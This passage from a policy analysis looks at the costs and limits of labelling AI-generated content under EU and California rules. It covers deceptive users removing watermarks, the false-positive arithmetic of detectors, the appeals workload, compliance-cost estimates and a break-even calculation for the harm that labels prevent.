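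### Honest posts keep their marks

The main problem with provenance signals is that the people who leave them in place mostly have nothing to hide, and more inspectors would not solve this. Someone who uses an AI picture of a fabricated disaster to collect money has a reason to remove the mark, unlike a charity that uses an AI picture to illustrate an appeal.

Suppose a platform carries 1,000 AI-made posts, 900 honest and 100 meant to deceive. If 90% of the honest posts and 20% of the deceptive ones still have the marks that identify them as AI-made, a platform that reads every mark will label 830 posts. Its coverage will be 83%, but 80 of the 100 deceptive posts will have no label. Fines for low coverage might raise the total to 90% without affecting those 80, because the remaining honest posts would be easier to find.

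The marks are still worth having because many people who spread fakes are careless or don't know that the mark exists. Google's watermark, for example, was still in the Nepal wave clip after the clip had spread. Marks probably work better against casual fakes than against organised fraud, though no audit has compared the two.

*California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 1000, warns that people can also put an AI mark on authentic content. A platform that read the mark correctly would then label a real recording as AI-generated. A politician could use that label to discredit genuine footage, even though the platform had followed its rules.

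Other fakes never had a mark, in some cases because they come from tools that don't add one, including modified copies of systems that originally did. SB 1000 only partly addresses this. If a provider learns that an identifiable licensee has altered its system to break the rules, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning. A warned licensee has 96 hours to report that it has fixed the system or stopped using it, and if it doesn't, the provider must tell the Attorney General. But the provider has no duty to look for such licensees, and the rule doesn't cover anonymous people who alter downloaded copies. A July 2025 draft of AB 853 went further and included a ban on software designed mainly to remove marks.

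The EU exempts personal use from its disclosure rules, so a private individual who posts a deepfake breaks none of them, even if the provider's mark has disappeared. The authority can then penalise nobody unless the platform has neglected its own duties under the DSA.

### Why a good detector makes many mistakes

A platform can look for unmarked AI content with a detector that analyzes the picture, sound or text itself. But most posts may not be AI-made, so even a small error rate would produce many wrong labels.

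If 10% of a million posts are AI-generated, a detector that catches 90% of the AI posts will correctly label 90,000. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 900,000 other posts, it will mislabel 45,000. A third of its 135,000 labels will then be wrong, even though it classifies 94.5% of all posts correctly.

In general, if a is the share of posts that are AI-made, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of other posts that it wrongly flags:

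Share of labels that are wrong = (1 − a)f / [(1 − a)f + as]

The table keeps s at 90% and changes the other two values.

| AI-made posts | Other posts wrongly flagged | Correct labels per million posts | Wrong labels per million posts | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 85% |
| 10% | 5% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| 50% | 5% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 5% |
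| 10% | 0.5% | 90,000 | 4,500 | 5% |

The first three rows show the same detector. Its labels are very unreliable on a platform with little AI content and fairly reliable on one where AI makes half the posts, so a platform can learn very little from a detector's advertised accuracy about how many labels will be wrong.

False labels remain a problem even if the platform reads marks first. Suppose half of the 100,000 AI posts carry a readable mark and the platform runs the detector on everything else. The detector catches 45,000 of the 50,000 unmarked AI posts but also wrongly flags 45,000 genuine posts, so half of its labels are wrong. Reading marks first reduces the number of AI posts the detector checks but not the number of genuine ones.

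A platform could make the detector more cautious, but it would then miss more fakes. A setting that caught 60% of AI posts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest would give 60,000 correct labels and 4,500 wrong ones. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a missed fake does compared with a wrong label. The DSA and its guidance don't help a platform decide because, as Rijsbosch and colleagues point out, they don't specify detection methods or how to handle the risk of mislabelling.

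The 2026 audit found very few wrong labels, which suggests that platforms are currently cautious about labeling content. They would probably become less cautious if regulators began to fine them for missed fakes but not for wrong labels.

### Appeals

Wrong labels lead to appeals, which people have to review. Suppose that 20% of wrongly labelled creators appeal, along with 5% of correctly labelled ones who hope to have the label removed anyway. In the first example, that makes 13,500 appeals per million posts, two thirds of them justified. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 1,125 hours, so a platform with 10 million posts a day would need about 1,400 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Wu and colleagues' model assumes that creators can appeal at no cost. The rates used here are invented, but they show why that assumption is generous, at least if it means that nobody bears the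 cost.

The DSA lets users complain when a platform restricts the visibility of their post, and the platform can't leave the decision on the complaint entirely to software. It is less clear whether an AI label counts as a restriction if the post otherwise circulates normally. A creator may also find it hard to prove that they didn't use AI. A photographer can produce the original file, but somebody who wrote a paragraph may have no evidence to offer.

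An appeal doesn't help when a label is accurate but misleading. Disability Rights California raised this problem during the debate on SB 1000. People with conditions such as ALS (a disease that can take away speech) may use an AI voice to say their own words. A label could make those words seem AI-generated and reveal the speaker's disability. Legislators responded with an exemption until 2029 for systems designed mainly as assistive technology, and a penalty of $50,000 a day for a provider that falsely claims to offer such a system.

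### What the official estimates cover

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost between €100 million and €500 million by 2025, but this covers only high-risk systems, which have much heavier duties. For all other AI, the summary assumes that businesses "would not have to incur any costs", even though it also mentions "minimal transparency obligations" for deepfakes. The estimate also leaves out the cost of marking every output, because legislators added that duty for providers after the 2021 proposal.

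*What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021) points out that the Commission also excluded some of the cost categories in the supporting study it drew on.

Critics of regulation have overstated compliance costs. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said the AI Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS (2021), the research institute behind the supporting study, replied that the think tank had probably applied a 17% compliance cost to all investment in AI. The Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk, so if investment was spread in the same proportion, that mistake alone would inflate the total by a factor of about seven to 20. CEPS was defending its own work, but its objection is sound. Neither side's estimate covers the cost of labelling AI-generated content.

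More recently, according to slides from the Council of the European Union, the digital omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws, is expected to save businesses €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The slides give no separate figure for labelling. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's chamber of labour, objects that the Commission relied on a staff document instead of carrying out a full impact assessment. The chamber has its own interest here, since it opposes what it regards as a weakening of consumer protection. Still, without such an assessment it is hard to know how much providers saved through the grace period for marking, or what losses the delay caused others.

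California's fiscal analyses count the state's costs but not companies' costs. They include the four staff and court time, at about $10,500 for an eight-hour day, and list the total cost to the courts as unknown.

### Who pays for what

| Cost | Who pays first | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Building marks, verification tools and label displays | Providers and platforms | No official estimate; mostly one-off |
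| Running detection | Platforms | No official estimate; rises with uploads |
| Appeals | Platforms and mislabelled creators | No official estimate; depends on the error rate |
| Reports and proof of compliance | Providers, deployers and platforms | No separate estimate for labelling |
| Lost income from labelled posts | Creators who use AI | Engagement measured, income assumed |
| Investigations and court cases | Taxpayers | Staffing forecast; cost of a court day known |

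One-off engineering costs are probably the easiest of these to keep down. The EU's icons are free, and SB 1000 lets a provider direct users to another party's verification tool if that tool can read the provider's marks. Detection and appeals matter more in the long run because they are ongoing costs. Both are small for a platform that only has to read marks, but not for one that must also guess whether unmarked content is AI-generated, as in China.

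Industry claims about feasibility need as much care as those about cost. Five of the ten AI tools in Rijsbosch and colleagues' upload test already put a visible watermark on their output, although TechNet, a technology lobby group, called California's visible labels "unfeasible" when it welcomed their removal. TechNet's complaint that the law makes developers police their customers is more plausible. SB 1000 partly addresses it by not requiring developers to monitor licensees.

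Cost was one reason for dropping the visible label. Another was that State Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, was concerned about the implied authenticity effect. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that visible labels are the easiest way for people to see where content came from. From January 2027, platforms will have to show users much of the same information, so dropping the label moves some of the work from providers to platforms.

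Creators' losses are the only private cost with good data, and those data measure engagement rather than income. The TikTok study and its accompanying experiments found a fall in likes of roughly 7%, but income would fall by the same percentage only if pay were proportional to likes. Much of the loss is also a transfer to other creators, because someone who skips a labelled video usually watches another one. Society loses mainly when the skipped video was better than its replacement or when the label was wrong.

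### Small platforms and small providers

Building a system to read marks on AI-generated content costs about the same whether it serves 2 million people or 200 million. If it cost €1 million, that would be 50 cents per user on the smaller platform and half a cent on the larger one. In its impact assessment, the Commission likewise expected small companies to bear similar costs to large ones for high-risk AI.

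Lawmakers have protected small platforms more than small providers. The DSA's risk duties and California's platform duties apply only to large platforms. But since SB 1000, a two-person company with a public image generator has had the same marking duty in California as Google.

The rules treat small providers differently from small platforms because a fake made with an obscure tool can still spread on Instagram, so exempting small providers would give deceptive users an obvious way to avoid the rules. A fake on a small platform reaches fewer people unless somebody copies it to a larger one, which then has a chance to detect it. However, a small provider that can't afford robust marks may leave the market, and official estimates don't include that loss.

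### Comparing cost with harm avoided

A regulator can work out how harmful fakes would have to be for a labelling rule to pay for itself. Suppose a rule costs €10 million a year, harmful fakes get 100 million views a year, and a third of those views carry a label. Based on Wittenberg and colleagues' result for the plain "AI-Generated" label, belief among people who see a labelled fake falls by about 6 percentage points. The rule then prevents 2 million cases of somebody believing a fake, and it breaks even if each case does €5 of harm on average.

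The German Instagram experiment implies that labels may also raise belief in unlabelled fakes by about 2 percentage points. If so, the rule would cause 1.3 million new cases, reducing the net benefit to about 0.7 million cases prevented. Each case would then have to cause €15 of harm for the rule to break even, and any harm from wrong labels would raise that threshold further.

A cost of €15 per believer is far too high for a faked celebrity holiday photo, but it might be low for a fake investment advertisement. If one believer in a thousand lost €20,000, the average loss would be €20 per believer. The same rule could therefore be worth its cost for advertising but not for entertainment, which is an argument for concentrating detection and human review where false beliefs can lead to large losses.

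The €10 million is invented because nobody has published the real figure. To replace it, a regulator would need to know how much more each platform spends on detection and appeals because of the law. Many platforms labelled AI content before they had to, so counting their whole labelling budget would overstate the law's cost. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* shows that a finer breakdown is possible. It treats transparency duties, the time firms spend learning the rules, and the costs they pass on to customers separately.

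The regulator would also need the number of wrong labels and the share of appeals that succeed, both of which platforms could supply. The average harm to each person who believes a fake is harder to find, because platforms know who watched a fake advertisement, while banks and the police know who lost money. The regulator would have to combine those records before it could estimate the losses a label had prevented.
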